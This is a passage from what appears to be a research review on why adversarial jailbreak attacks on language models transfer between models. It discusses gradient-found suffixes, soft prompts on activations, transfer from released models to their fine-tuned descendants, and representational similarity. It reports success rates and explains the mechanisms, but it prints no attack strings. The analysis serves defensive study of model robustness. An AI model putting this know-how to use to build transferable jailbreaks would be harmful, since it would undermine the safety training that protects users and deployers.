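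The student may simply have become easier to attack, though. Counting only prompts that are strong on the student partly addresses this. It would also be useful to test the new suffixes on a third model that the student had not imitated. If they worked better there too, imitation would have produced better suffixes in general rather than ones suited to the teacher. Imitation within a model family would be a natural placebo, because it doesn't change how similar the models are.

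Transfer also didn't follow the same curve as similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at a single layer, when transfer depends on the whole model. It's hard to conclude more from three pairs and one training set-up.

The student saw no examples of refusal, so it could not have copied the teacher's refusal habits from them. Shared refusal data are therefore not necessary for a rise in transfer. But imitating a model means training on text that the model wrote, so the experiment changes the data and the representations together. The result does not rule out the broader explanation that transfer rises because the models share training data.

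### Attacking the input or the activations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks on its activations usually don't. If shared representations carry attacks from model to model, one might instead expect attacks applied directly to the representations to transfer best.

The paper begins with a proof about two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates. Each network turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and multiplies it by a readout $w$. For example, the first network might represent an input as (2, 1) and read it out with (1, 0), which gives 2. The second stores the numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 2), and reads them out with (0, 1), which also gives 2. Any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs, because the networks always give the same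 answer. But adding (−3, 0) directly to the activations affects them differently. The first network's vector becomes (−1, 1) and its output changes to −1, while the second network's vector becomes (−2, 2) and its output is still 2.

In general, let the second network's coordinates be a random rotation of the first's, with $H$ dimensions. The best attack on the first network's activations does, on average, no harm to the second. The typical size of its effect, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

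$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

which is 1.2% for $H = 4096$, a common size for a chat model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Half of the time even that small effect points the wrong way.

The experiments matter more than the proof, which assumes that the two networks agree on every input, including nonsense. For input attacks, that agreement is what needs explaining. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

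Soft prompts optimized against eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families worked on their source models, though results varied widely between runs. They almost never worked on other models with embedding vectors of the same length. The comparison with text triggers relies mostly on suffix results from Zou and colleagues, which came from different models, so soft prompts and text were mostly not compared on the same models.

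They did test suffixes on 16 models that accept both images and text, but gave them no images, so in effect they were testing language models. Suffixes found on two of the models worked on between 0% and 100% of requests to the other 14, and seemed to do better on models that shared an underlying language model with the one the suffix was found on. So attacks on the input can transfer, but these results don't show that they generally do.

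Does this contradict the shared-representation account? It would if "similar representations" meant the same coordinates. Gupta and colleagues also made 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model by fine-tuning it on different data, and soft prompts moved between these versions easily, often with no loss. Their two similarity measures help to explain why:

| | Versions of one Llama model | Independently developed models |
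|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between activations for the same text | above 0.9 | below 0.05 |
| CKA | above 0.99 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |
| Soft prompts transfer? | usually | almost never |

Some independent models represent nearly the same similarities between texts (a CKA of 0.99) even though their coordinates are unrelated. A soft prompt needs matching coordinates to transfer between models, but a string of tokens does not.

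The result therefore refines the account. For a text attack to transfer, two models need to share the pattern of relations between inputs, which is what Angell and colleagues measured.

A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, adds that text enters models through a "shared, discrete tokenizer". This is imprecise, because Llama, Qwen and Mistral models can receive the same text but tokenize it differently. In the older classifiers, a change of tokenization can greatly reduce transfer.

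### From a released model to its descendants

Fine-tuned versions of one model are the extreme case of similarity, and a common one, since many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight released chat models on five tasks each, including mathematics and programming, and tested whether attacks found on each released model also worked on its fine-tuned versions.

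Similar models often share the same weaknesses. Averaged over the eight models, suffixes that the 2023 search found on the ancestor succeeded on 22% of requests when tried on the descendants, compared with 50% for suffixes found on the descendants directly. Attacks from a model's own ancestor also worked better than attacks from unrelated models, except on the descendants of Llama 2 7B Chat. There, suffixes from an ensemble, found without using the ancestor, succeeded on 40% of requests, compared with 24% for the ancestor's own suffixes. The ensemble's suffixes averaged only 13% overall.

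Tan, Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of transfer inside the released model. They recorded its activations on the attack prompts and trained a linear classifier to predict, from these alone, which prompts would also break a fine-tuned descendant. They then tested the classifier on a descendant left out of its training. For Llama 2 7B Chat, its accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even when the left-out descendant had been fine-tuned on mathematics and the others on general instructions.

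If only 24% of prompts transfer, as with the suffixes above, a rule that always predicts failure is right 76% of the time. The classifier's 75% accuracy is therefore unimpressive unless the test had about as many prompts that transfer as prompts that don't, and an AUROC would have been more informative. Accuracy did rise with depth, which suggests that the classifier picked up a real signal.

Descendants of one model are probably vulnerable to many of the same prompts, and these may simply be the prompts that work best on the ancestor. That would match Angell and colleagues' finding that a prompt's strength on the source model predicts transfer. Tan, Wen and colleagues prefer a more specific explanation, that transferable prompts push activations out of a region that handles safety, and that ordinary fine-tuning leaves this region mostly in place.

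A model can stay very close to its ancestor and still lose its ancestor's weaknesses if someone trains it for that purpose, as Du and colleagues did with their trap tokens.

### Are all models becoming alike?

Angell and colleagues connect their result to a much broader conjecture. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger models and more varied data and tasks drive this convergence. The name comes from Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of real things. Images and text would be two kinds of shadow, and good enough models would infer the same objects behind both.

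If models grow more similar as they improve, and similarity causes shared weaknesses, attacks should transfer better to newer models. Results on commercial models don't seem to fit this prediction. Strings found on a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those systems also had more safety training than older ones, and perhaps filters, which could hide growing similarity between the underlying models.

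Researchers also disagree about how much models' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a narrower, "Aristotelian" version, in which only local neighbourhoods converge. It calibrates the similarity measures by correcting them for the scores that unrelated representations would get. After calibration, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, but most of the growth in CKA, a measure of global similarity, disappears. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that this disappearance can come from calibrating a maximum taken over many layers, so global convergence remains an open question. They also point out that the original hypothesis claims very strong agreement based on neighbour overlap, a weak criterion.

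Angell and colleagues also used neighbour overlap, so their link between similarity and transfer rests on the kind of convergence that has held up best. That kind of convergence gives less support to Gupta and colleagues' further speculation that convergence might one day let attacks on activations transfer between any two models. Such transfer would require models to agree on far more than neighbours, and according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards convergence in larger models weakens as the required agreement gets stricter.
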